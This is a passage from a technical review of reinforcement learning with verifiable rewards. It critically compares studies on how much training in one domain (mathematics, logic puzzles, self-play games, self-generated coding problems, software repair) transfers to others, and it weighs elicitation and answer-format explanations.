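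In a longer run on mathematics, Hu and colleagues tested the model every 100 steps. After 100 steps, its scores had changed by +1.7 points in-domain and −0.3 out-of-domain. After 1,200 steps, the changes were +4.7 and −1.5. The gap between the two changes widened from 2.1 to 6.2 points, and better mathematics scores accounted for nearly three quarters of the widening. But after one pass through the training data, the MATH500 score had fallen from 84.2 to 72.6, while scores on two other mathematics benchmarks had risen by 8.5 and 9.2 points.

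Two variants tested whether the result depends on the algorithm or the starting model.

| Starting model and algorithm | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | +3.13 | −1.81 | 4.94 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO (a modified GRPO) | +3.96 | −1.27 | 5.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.47 | +1.41 | 5.06 |

Hu and colleagues conclude from the similar gaps that generalisation is weak whatever the starting model. Despite the gap, Meta's Llama model still improved outside mathematics by a small but statistically significant amount. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1 to 53.5 and its TabFact score from 55.3 to 66.2, while its MBPP score fell from 56.1 to 39.5. Because 20.1 is very low for a multiple-choice exam, some of the gain may come from stating answers more clearly.

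### Six domains with checkable answers

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a larger matrix of training and test domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their dataset, Guru, has 92,000 problems in six domains. A program checks the answers to most problems, but in science a small verifier model compares each answer with a reference. They used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B-Base, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain.

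| Test domain | Benchmarks | Effect of training on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500, AMC, AIME 2024 | Clear gains on MATH500 and AMC, much smaller on AIME |
| Code | HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench | Clear gains on HumanEval and MBPP, much smaller on LiveCodeBench |
| Science | SuperGPQA | Clear gains |
| Logic | ARC-AGI, zebra puzzles, ordering puzzles | Little, and almost none on ARC-AGI |
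| Simulation (working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it) | CodeI/O | Almost none |
| Tabular | HiTab, MultiHiertt | Little at 7 billion parameters, modest gains at 32 billion |

Logic, simulation and tabular tasks improved mainly after training on their own data. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores less on the harder benchmarks than on the easier ones. AIME and LiveCodeBench still improved with training in their own domains, so their difficulty limits transfer from other domains more than it limits learning from in-domain data.

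Cheng and colleagues coloured each column of the matrix by (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest), so the best training domain gets the warmest colour whether its lead is 2 points or 40. From each run, they kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest average score over all the tests. This favours checkpoints that still do well outside the training domain, and could hide losses like those that Hu and colleagues saw late in training.

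A separate experiment on difficulty shows such losses. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on either unfiltered mathematics problems or mostly hard ones. The model trained on mostly hard problems scored higher in mathematics, by 2.8 points on MATH500 and 5.9 on AIME, but lower on two easy tests from other domains, by 9.2 points on HumanEval and 3.0 on HiTab. On two harder tests from those domains, it scored 0.4 points lower (LiveCodeBench) and 3.5 points higher (MultiHiertt). Its accuracy on the two easy tests collapsed after about 100 and 150 training steps.

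Training on all six domains together matched or beat training on the test domain alone on most benchmarks. The mixture contained all 3,000 problems from each domain, so it was six times as large as each single-domain set. Hu and colleagues instead kept the total at 40,000 when they mixed their three domains, and their model gained 1.9 points on code but lost 3.6 on mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge. Mixing may work less well when it reduces the number of examples from each domain.

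### How common a domain is in pretraining

Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern in their matrix to the base model's pretraining data. Mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining text, so the model already has abilities in these domains that it does not reliably use. Training on almost any reasoning task can elicit them. Logic puzzles, program simulation and questions about tables are rarer, so the model has less existing ability to elicit and has to learn from examples of the task itself.

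Earlier experiments cited by Cheng and colleagues support the first half of this account. In those experiments, Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Such rewards carry no mathematical information, so the models must already have had the ability.

Cheng and colleagues compared pass@k before and after training on the full Guru dataset. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at k = 64, as we would expect if training only elicited abilities the base model already had. At 32 billion parameters, however, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME at every k tested. On zebra puzzles, where the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues, the trained models solved puzzles that the base models did not solve in repeated attempts. The k at which a base model catches up also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls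 how varied a model's answers are.

Cheng and colleagues did not measure how common each domain is in Qwen's pretraining data, which weakens the account. The rare domains are also often the hard ones, and difficulty alone could explain why scores on ARC-AGI and CodeI/O barely changed. Answer format is another possible explanation. Each copy was trained until its scores levelled off, to make sure it had learned to follow the instructions. The trained copies can therefore be compared with one another, but any comparison with the base model still includes the gain from learning to answer in the correct format.

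The full Guru models were also tested on two benchmarks from outside the six domains, IFEval and LiveBench. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.8 on IFEval and 18.6 on LiveBench, slightly below the 39.6 and 19.8 of General-Reasoner, which was trained from the same base model on a narrower range of subjects. The 32-billion-parameter model roughly tied its best rival on IFEval and beat it by 5.5 points on LiveBench. It led by 44 points on zebra puzzles, which were in its training data. Most of the benefit of broad training was therefore in the domains it covered.

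### Later matrices

The clearest recurring pattern is that logic puzzles need their own training data. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who always tells the truth (knights) and who always lies (knaves). Training on these puzzles raised the base model's score from 17.9 to 94.3, compared with 26.7 after training on mathematics and 13.9 after training on code. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems per domain. Its logic test uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, and its puzzle test draws on 36 other types. The table gives gains in points between the first and last training steps.

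| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. The puzzles can hardly teach algebra, so most of their gain must come from drawing out skills the model already had or from teaching it the answer format.

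Answer format appears to have affected both the GPQA scores here and the ACPBench scores in the mathematics-only experiment. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25 percent on average, but the untrained model scored only 8 to 11 percent, and mathematics training raised that only to 19.6 percent. The science training data were all multiple-choice questions, which may partly explain why they helped most.

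Transfer also depends on what the model learned before. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its GPQA score fell from 38.3 to 25.4. When they reversed the order, its final score was 40.8. With three domains, the average final score ranged from 56.3 (science, then mathematics, then logic) to 70.0 (logic, then mathematics, then science). Mixing all three from the start gave 71.9.

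Two other matrices from 2026 differ on how useful mathematics is as a training domain. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) used small models and 1,000 problems from each of Guru's six domains. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for mathematics. Overall, tables were among the best training domains and mathematics was the worst.

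To look for a reason, they compared gradients, the directions in which each domain's training pushes the weights. If g_a and g_b are the gradients for domains a and b, a small training step of size η on domain a changes the loss on domain b according to

L_b(θ − η g_a) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g_a · g_b).

The step helps domain b if g_a · g_b is positive and harms it if negative. The gradients for mathematics and code aligned weakly, and often negatively, with those of the other domains, while the gradients for tables aligned with those for simulation, science and logic. Yang and colleagues suggest that models already trained heavily on mathematics and code only sharpen those skills when they train on more. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' explanation, since training on other domains could easily improve a domain that is common in pretraining, even if training on that domain does little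 for the others.

The June result seems to conflict with Guru's finding that simulation needs its own data. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Guru's simulation column contains only CodeI/O, which is very hard, while the June tests also include the easier CruxEval. When Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on all six domains, sampled at random, its CodeI/O score rose by 2 points and its CruxEval scores by about 20.

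In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang reported the opposite about mathematics in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Zhu and Kang had also worked on *Breaking Barriers*. Starting from Qwen3.5-4B, training on one domain improved performance on another in nine of the twelve pairs tested. Mathematics was the strongest training domain, raising the general knowledge score by 25.9 points. It was also the hardest domain to improve by training on others, and training on SQL (database queries) lowered the mathematics score by 4.0 points.

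The figures after training in this matrix are lower bounds on accuracy, which hold with 95 percent confidence. The bound subtracts

(1 + 1/√n) √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

from the measured accuracy, where m is the number of test problems, n is the number of answers to each and δ is 0.05. With 4,096 problems and 64 answers each, this comes to about 2.4 points. Small losses in the matrix may therefore be small gains in measured accuracy, and the loss of 4.0 is closer to 1.6.

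Format is a likely cause of the gain on general knowledge, because answers there, as in mathematics, count only if the model boxes them. The small size of the trained change also supports this explanation. Zhu and colleagues first trained a full-sized teacher in each domain, then distilled it into a student by changing only 3,984 numbers, which compress to less than a kilobyte. That leaves little room for new knowledge, so the large gains look more like elicitation or a new way of answering.

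Across the matrices, only the pattern for logic puzzles is consistent.

| Pattern | Studies that found it | Studies with a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles improve mainly from their own data | Cheng and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Yang and colleagues, February 2026 | None of these |
| Mathematics improves readily from other training | Cheng and colleagues; Yang and colleagues, February 2026 | Zhu and colleagues; Li and colleagues, after code training on the base model |
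| Mathematics training helps with code | Hu and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| Mathematics is one of the best training domains | Zhu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Simulation needs its own data | Cheng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, June 2026 |

The code results in Li and colleagues' study show how fragile these patterns can be. Mathematics training raised the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1 to 82.0 but lowered its MBPP score from 64.8 to 39.2, so the average fell. MBPP scores are very sensitive to the template, the fixed text placed around each question. One puzzle-trained model scored 3.0, 51.8 and 64.4 on MBPP with three different templates.

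### Why the headlines conflict

Hu and colleagues reported that gains from RLVR generalise poorly, while Huan and colleagues reported that they transfer well. Their controlled experiments on mathematics share three benchmarks, and scores on all three moved in the same direction.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B-Base (Huan and colleagues) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 60.4 to 87.8 | 84.2 to 87.1 |
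| AIME 2024 | 13.0 to 55.7 | 27.9 to 31.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 to 40.6 | 17.5 to 20.3 |

Huan and colleagues compared RLVR with SFT, which often worsened performance outside mathematics. Hu and colleagues had no SFT model, and compared RLVR's gains outside the training domain with its gains inside it. RLVR can transfer better than SFT and still help much less outside its training domain than within it.

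Applying each study's measure to the other study's results reverses the main conclusions. In the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, RLVR raised the four mathematics scores by an average of 26.2 points and the eight others by 14.2. This 12-point gap is more than twice the 4.9-point gap that Hu and colleagues took as a sign of poor generalisation. Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index is a ratio of relative gains. For the small model, mathematics scores rose by only 6.0 percent and code scores by 12.5 percent (leaving out one benchmark with a starting score of zero), so the index for code is about 207, which would count as excellent transfer. For the knowledge-heavy tests, the index is about −67.

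The choice of test domains explains some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Both found gains in programming and little change in medicine, where the larger model's score rose by 2.6 points on one test and the smaller model's scores on two tests changed by +2.0 and −2.8. Only Hu and colleagues tested law and finance, and only Huan and colleagues tested planning and conversation. In those last two domains, the largest gains came from very low starting scores. Nobody has run both models on all the tests from both studies.

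The difference between the starting models probably matters more. Qwen3-14B-Base was a raw base model, so training could still bring out ability it already had and teach it the answer format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason at length from R1, and further mathematics training improved it by only about 3 points, which left little to transfer to other domains.

Li and colleagues partly tested whether apparent transfer comes from learning to answer in the required form. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same training. On zebra puzzles, the base model's score rose from 0.3 to 21.5 after mathematics training and to 31.2 after code training. The instruction-tuned model started at 31.5 and scored 29.7 after mathematics training and 32.1 after code training. The apparent transfer on these puzzles disappears when the starting model can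 already answer in the required form. Some transfer remained on knights and knaves puzzles, where mathematics training raised the base model's score by 8.9 points and the instruction-tuned model's by 14.9.

The Llama variant's out-of-domain change was positive, while the distilled model's was negative, which is further evidence that the starting model matters. The two models also differ in size and family, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of earlier training on reasoning.

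The evidence on model size is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found similar matrices at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that size makes little difference in that range, but they did not test 1.5 billion. Hu and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of released models and found no sign that larger ones generalise better. Their comparison gives an Absolute Zero model an out-of-domain change of −38.8, while their main results give it −23.3, and it includes a pair of finance models with different starting models. Separating the effect of size from that of earlier training would require training raw and distilled versions of the same model at both sizes on the same problems, which none of these researchers did.

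## Self-play on games and self-made coding problems

In the experiments so far, models trained mostly on problems that people had written or collected. A model can also produce its own training material by playing games against itself, or by writing programs and working out what they do. This material looks nothing like a mathematics exam, so if training on it raises mathematics scores, it is very unlikely that the training leaked test questions or taught new theorems. The remaining explanations are a shared procedure, elicitation and a learned answer format, which are harder to tell apart.

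### One model on both sides of the board

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three two-player text games: TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn Poker, each player gets one card from a three-card deck, and they bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources that they value differently.

In a training round, the same model plays both sides. On each turn it reads the position and its role, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. The winner's reward is 1, the loser's is −1, and a draw gives 0. The training program keeps a running average b of past rewards for each game and role, and uses it to turn the reward R into an advantage A:

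b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, then A = R − b.

Every reply the player wrote during the game gets the same advantage. The two roles have separate averages because they are unequal. Suppose the first player in TicTacToe has an average of 0.4. A win raises the average to 0.43 and gives an advantage of 0.57, while a loss lowers it to 0.33 and gives an advantage of −1.33, so an expected win changes the model less than a surprising loss. In the next round, the updated model again plays both sides, so its opponent has improved too. Without separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 percent.

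After 400 updates, Liu and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, a science test (GPQA-Diamond) and a multiple-choice test covering many subjects (MMLU-Pro). For comparison, they used SFT to train the same starting models on 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table gives the average of the eight scores.

| Starting model | Before | SFT on expert games | Self-play |
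|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

(For the last model, Liu and colleagues report a gain of about 2 points, but the eight scores they list give 1.0.)

The three base models gained 8.0 to 10.5 points. The other three, which had already learned to answer as assistants or to reason at length, gained 1.0 to 2.0. Limited room for improvement may explain the small gains of the two strongest models, but not that of Llama, which started at 23.9.

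Self-play had a higher average score than SFT for every model. Doubling the expert games to about 52,000 did not close the gap for the smaller Qwen base model, whose SFT average stayed at 39.7. Across three random seeds, that model averaged 44.5 with self-play and 39.6 with SFT, each varying by about half a point. But SFT still produced more than half of self-play's gain on both Qwen base models. As in the mathematics experiments, the comparison changes both the training method and the source of the training text, because the SFT text came from another model.

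Part of the gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer. Games lasted an average of 1.7 moves before training and 7.6 after 128 updates. A TicTacToe win takes at least five moves, so many early games must have ended because a player made an illegal or unreadable move. In Pig Dice, a dice game that was not part of the training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2 percent of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 97.6 percent after training on TicTacToe alone. TicTacToe involves no dice or probabilities, so the model more likely learned to give usable answers than to judge risk.

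A control experiment shows that this explanation is incomplete. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, so it must have learned to make readable moves. Yet its average on the six mathematics benchmarks fell from 32.4 to 29.4, whereas self-play on the same game raised it to 42.0. On the two other benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, training against the fixed opponent raised scores by 4.7 and 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 and 10.5 after self-play, so about three quarters of the self-play gains on these two benchmarks did not need an opponent that kept improving.

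### Counting patterns of reasoning

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to reasoning habits the model develops in the games. For example, a player holding the jack in Kuhn Poker can compare the expected value of calling a bet (a certain loss of two chips) with that of folding (a loss of one). Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns in 290 games of Kuhn Poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems, taken from the start, middle and end of training. Three patterns appeared in both the games and the solutions.

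| Pattern | Share of games, late in training | Share of mathematics solutions, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising a regularity | 35% | 45% |

The two percentages in each row come from different kinds of problem, so their ratio does not measure transfer, although Liu and colleagues read the first row as near-perfect transfer and the last as amplification. A model that had never played poker might also work through cases in 71 percent of its mathematics solutions, since mathematics problems often require case analysis. Measuring transfer requires comparing mathematics solutions from before and after training on games. The patterns did become more common over training, which is consistent with transfer, but reinforcement learning on mathematics problems might have had the same effect.

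A pattern's frequency also doesn't show that it helped. One example meant to illustrate transfer asks for the average of A + BC + DEF over all assignments of six given numbers to the letters. The model calculates the average of BC by multiplying the average of B by the average of C. This requires B and C to be independent, but they aren't, because the same number can't be assigned to both. GPT-4.1 would still count this mistaken step as an expected-value calculation.

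Results from single games also suggest that the specific habits play a limited role. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on poker alone raised its average by 9.4 points, TicTacToe alone by 7.3 and negotiation alone by 6.0. Poker's lead fits the idea that calculating expected values helps. But TicTacToe, which has no hidden information or chance, produced most of that gain, so much of the benefit must come from something the games have in common.

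### Rewarding reasoning that looks general

A player can win by enumerating the possibilities or by remembering that a king beats a queen, and SPIRAL rewards both equally. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour the first kind of reasoning. They kept SPIRAL's three games and had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of the trajectories. The grades change the advantage to

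A′ = A × φ + 0.2ψ.

The factor φ runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the reasoning uses abstract concepts, a clear structure and general principles. The term ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens over the game, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions.

Multiplying by φ has the odd effect of penalizing a loss more when the player reasoned abstractly. The full penalty applies when φ is near 1, but it almost disappears when the player relies on rules of thumb and φ is near 0. φ therefore makes the model learn more from games in which it reasoned abstractly, whether it won or lost, but does not directly reward abstraction. ψ adds a reward whatever the result.

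Feng and colleagues report scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on the eight benchmarks that SPIRAL used. The scores average 33.1 before training, 37.5 after their own run of SPIRAL, 40.8 with φ alone and 43.3 with both terms, which suggests that each term helped. However, the largest gains were on small tests. The AIME 2024 score rose from 10 to 20 percent, or from three correct answers out of 30 to six.

Feng and colleagues' run of SPIRAL matters as much as their own method because it shows how SPIRAL performs when another group tests it. The run gained 4.4 points on average, less than half of the original 10.5. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition test did not change, and its score on another, AMC 2023, fell from 50 to 45. The training was probably much shorter, since Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours per run, while the original ran for 25 hours on eight processors of a more powerful type.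 They also seem to have scored the competition tests on one attempt per question, while Liu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts. The original SPIRAL average of 44.5 is higher than STRATAGEM's 43.3, but the comparison is rough because the test conditions differed.

Two other language models largely agreed with GPT-4's grades. Five human raters, who did not know which model had written each passage, also found STRATAGEM's reasoning more abstract than SPIRAL's (4.06 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). The grades therefore reflect a difference that others can recognise, but it is still unclear whether abstraction caused the better scores. GPT-4's grades also reward clear, organised writing, and they add a stronger model's judgement to a method that otherwise relied only on game results. Rewarding reasoning that is equally clear but tied to the game would separate the effect of abstraction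 from that of clarity.

### Algebra from algorithmic puzzles

Generated puzzles are another source of unlimited training material. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a set of more than 100 generators that create puzzles of adjustable difficulty and check the answers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle at a time, then tested it on the others. The table gives accuracy for two of the training categories, with a dash where they did not report a test.

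| Test category | Before training | After algorithmic tasks | After games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 45.2 | – |
| Cognition (such as number sequences) | 11.6 | – | 24.7 |
| ARC (patterns in grids) | 6.5 | – | 4.3 |

Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that algorithmic tasks teach step-by-step procedures that also help with algebra. The results after training on games point to a less specific cause. In a separate experiment, training on games raised accuracy on an unseen game only from 0 to 3.3 percent. If the model barely learned to play, skill at games cannot explain a 21.8-point gain in algebra. The training also gave a small reward for correct formatting, which the model learned almost immediately. The tests gave no points for formatting alone, but they may still have marked correct answers wrong because of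 their format.

Results on established benchmarks also suggest that the Qwen model mainly needed to learn how to present an answer. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, it rose from 48.5 to 58.2 on MATH, where the prompt contained no worked examples. It gained only 0.5 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics whose prompt included eight worked examples. A model that needs to learn presentation should gain most where it has no examples to follow, although the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K, both within the margin of error.

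### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) went further by having one model write the problems as well as solve them. Each problem has a program, an input and an output. The model proposes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output, discarding programs that crash or give a different result when run again. The model then sees part of the problem and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several example inputs and outputs. The model started with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

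If the model solves a proposed problem in a share s of its attempts, its reward for proposing that problem is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1.

The model receives a reward of 0.875 for creating a problem that it solves in one of eight attempts, and no reward for creating one that it always or never solves. The reward for solving a problem depends on whether the answer is right, and an unreadable answer receives the largest penalty. Both rewards train the same weights, so the problems can become harder as the model improves.

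Zhao and colleagues tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score rose 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, from 27.5 to 38.4. It rose 15.2 points, from 23.9 to 39.1, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version that Alibaba had trained further on code. The researchers compare these gains with an average of 0.65 points for six models that other groups had trained on human-written coding problems.

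The models' different starting points partly explain that contrast. Four of the six models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's assistant, which already scored 37.0 on mathematics. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, so Absolute Zero's advantage over comparable models is about 11 points rather than 14.5. Absolute Zero's final scores are only 1.4 and 2.1 points above those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

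With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method scored 38.4 in mathematics. Training only on predicting outputs reduced the score to 32.0, while letting the model propose problems without training it to do so reduced it to 36.0. The variety of tasks therefore contributed more than learning to propose good problems.

In an independent re-test, Hu and colleagues found that the 7B Coder version gained 30.12 points in-domain, which covers only code, and lost 23.31 points out-of-domain. The loss comes mainly from the collapse on LegalBench described earlier, which outweighed gains in all four mathematics scores.

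The in-domain gain on MBPP, to 76.8 percent, is doubtful because it starts from the near-zero score mentioned earlier. Zhao and colleagues tested the same two models on a stricter version of MBPP and measured 69.3 percent before training and 69.6 after. The untrained model could write these programs but did not write them in a form the re-test accepted. The original gain across three programming benchmarks was 5.0 points.

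The mathematics gains at different model sizes also differ between the original evaluation and the re-test. The table compares the original averages over six benchmarks with simple averages over the re-test's four.

| Coder version | Gain in mathematics, original test | Gain in mathematics, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | +7.7 | −0.8 |
| 7B | +15.2 | +28.0 |
| 14B | +22.8 | +3.3 |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that larger models benefit more, but the re-test does not support this. In the re-test, the 14B model's starting average in mathematics is only 9.5, which is implausibly low and again suggests unreadable answers. The same problem reverses the out-of-domain result for the 14B version, to +24.34. Before training, the 14B model scored 4.0 on LegalBench, where the 7B model had scored 61.7.

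### Elicitation or new ability

The main objection to all these results is that the models could already do the mathematics and that training only made them do it more often. Two groups of experiments from 2025 made this objection persuasive.

Shao, Li and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards that carried no useful information. Rewarding attempts at random raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but GRPO's limit on each update tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For Qwen, one such behaviour was reasoning by writing Python code, which it did often and with good results. The uninformative rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

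Yue, Chen and colleagues compared pass@k before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. Distillation from a stronger teacher did extend the range of problems a model could solve. On this view, practising on its own attempts makes a model more reliable, but new abilities have to come from elsewhere. Several of the researchers, including Andrew Zhao, had also worked on Absolute Zero.

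Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, applied the same test to the 3B and 7B Coder versions of Absolute Zero, using two programming benchmarks and AIME. Training helped at small k, while the base models had a slight but not statistically significant lead at large k. The programming results are more informative because a program is very unlikely to pass its tests by luck, whereas AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23 percent of the time.

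Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that self-play cannot teach a model a solution to which the base model gives zero probability. This is true, because training can only reinforce solutions the model sometimes writes. But language models give nearly every text some probability. The theorem therefore allows training to raise a solution's chance from one in a billion to one in ten, and most people would call that a new ability.

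The strongest counterevidence comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, instructions and logic puzzles, including puzzles from Reasoning Gym. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed in every attempt. In mathematics, where the original was already strong, the advantage often shrank or disappeared at large k. Cheng and colleagues found a similar split between AIME and zebra puzzles at 7 billion parameters. RLVR can apparently add abilities in domains where the model starts out weak and is trained directly, but the gains at issue here are in mathematics after training on something else.

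Results outside the Qwen family are mixed. Octothinker, a Llama descendant with extra training to prepare it for reinforcement learning, gained 8.0 points from SPIRAL, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. Nearly half of that gain came from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and its starting score on GPQA-Diamond was below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its average on the six mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.7 points. Absolute Zero raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics average from 3.4 to 6.8, close to the 7.2 that another group reached by training it on actual mathematics problems. The small gain may therefore reflect how little mathematics the model could do initially, which is also what we would expect if the training elicits abilities the model already has.

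SPIRAL's controls rule out some simple versions of the objection, such as a lucky run or too little SFT data. Liu and colleagues also trained a model against an opponent that moved at random. The model's performance collapsed, which they take as evidence that spurious rewards cannot explain their gains. But random moves by an opponent are not random rewards, since the player still wins more often by playing well. A closer equivalent to Shao and colleagues' experiment would be to let the model play itself as usual and then decide the winner by coin toss. Another useful control would reward every legal, readable move, whoever wins. STRATAGEM's controls, which concern its graders and its two added terms, do not test for elicitation either.

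SPIRAL's best clue about what games teach comes from an experiment designed for another purpose. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on games, on 12,000 mathematics problems, or on both in turn. Games alone raised the average by 10.5 points and mathematics alone by 12.0. Games followed by mathematics raised it by 12.5, and mathematics followed by games by 14.1. Both are far below the 22.5 expected if the two taught separate skills and their gains added in full. Ordinary mathematics training therefore also supplied most of what the model gained from games. The shared gain could be a general procedure or better use of existing ability. A 2026 experiment described earlier makes the second explanation more plausible, because Zhu and colleagues reproduced large gains across domains by changing only 3,984 numbers in a model. Running pass@k on SPIRAL's models, with programming problems as well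 as mathematics, would test that explanation directly.

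## Training on software repair

Fixing a bug in a real program takes more steps than solving a contest problem. The model receives a project's repository and an *issue*, a report of something wrong or missing, and has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the files. A common test is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues from the code-sharing site GitHub. A patch counts as a solution only if the project's tests pass afterwards. Researchers have trained models on such repairs and tested them on tasks ranging from mathematics to the same bugs under a different scaffold. Some of the largest losses in performance occurred when only the scaffold changed.

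### Rewarding patches that resemble the real one

Running a project's tests after every attempt is expensive, and many projects are hard to install. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, did without running any code during training. They took past repairs from GitHub and showed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Meta's 70-billion-parameter assistant, the issue and the full text of the relevant files. The model reasoned and proposed a patch, and a program compared it with the patch that the developers had accepted:

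R = −1 if the format is wrong, and R = similarity(proposed patch, real patch) otherwise.

A standard Python tool for comparing sequences calculates the similarity as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both texts. Two 100-character patches with 80 characters in common therefore score 0.8. This measure ignores what the code does, so a patch that fixes the bug in an unusual way can score lower than one that copies the real patch but reverses a comparison. Rewarding similarity still worked better than rewarding only exact matches, which were so rare that the average reward stayed near zero.

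Wei and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 1,600 steps. For comparison, they ran SFT on the same starting model. The SFT data combined repair solutions that Llama itself had written from the same source material with general coding and conversation data. They tested both models on five kinds of task that the reinforcement training had not covered.

| Benchmark | Before | SFT | Reinforcement | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: lead over SFT |
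|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 | +3.7 | +6.7 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, from instructions (using libraries) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 | +2.7 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completing code | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 0.0 | +4.8 |
| CRUXEval, finding a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 | +11.1 | +3.2 |
| CRUXEval, predicting its output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 | +13.6 | +0.4 |
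| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 | +10.5 | +19.7 |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 | +0.3 | +1.6 |

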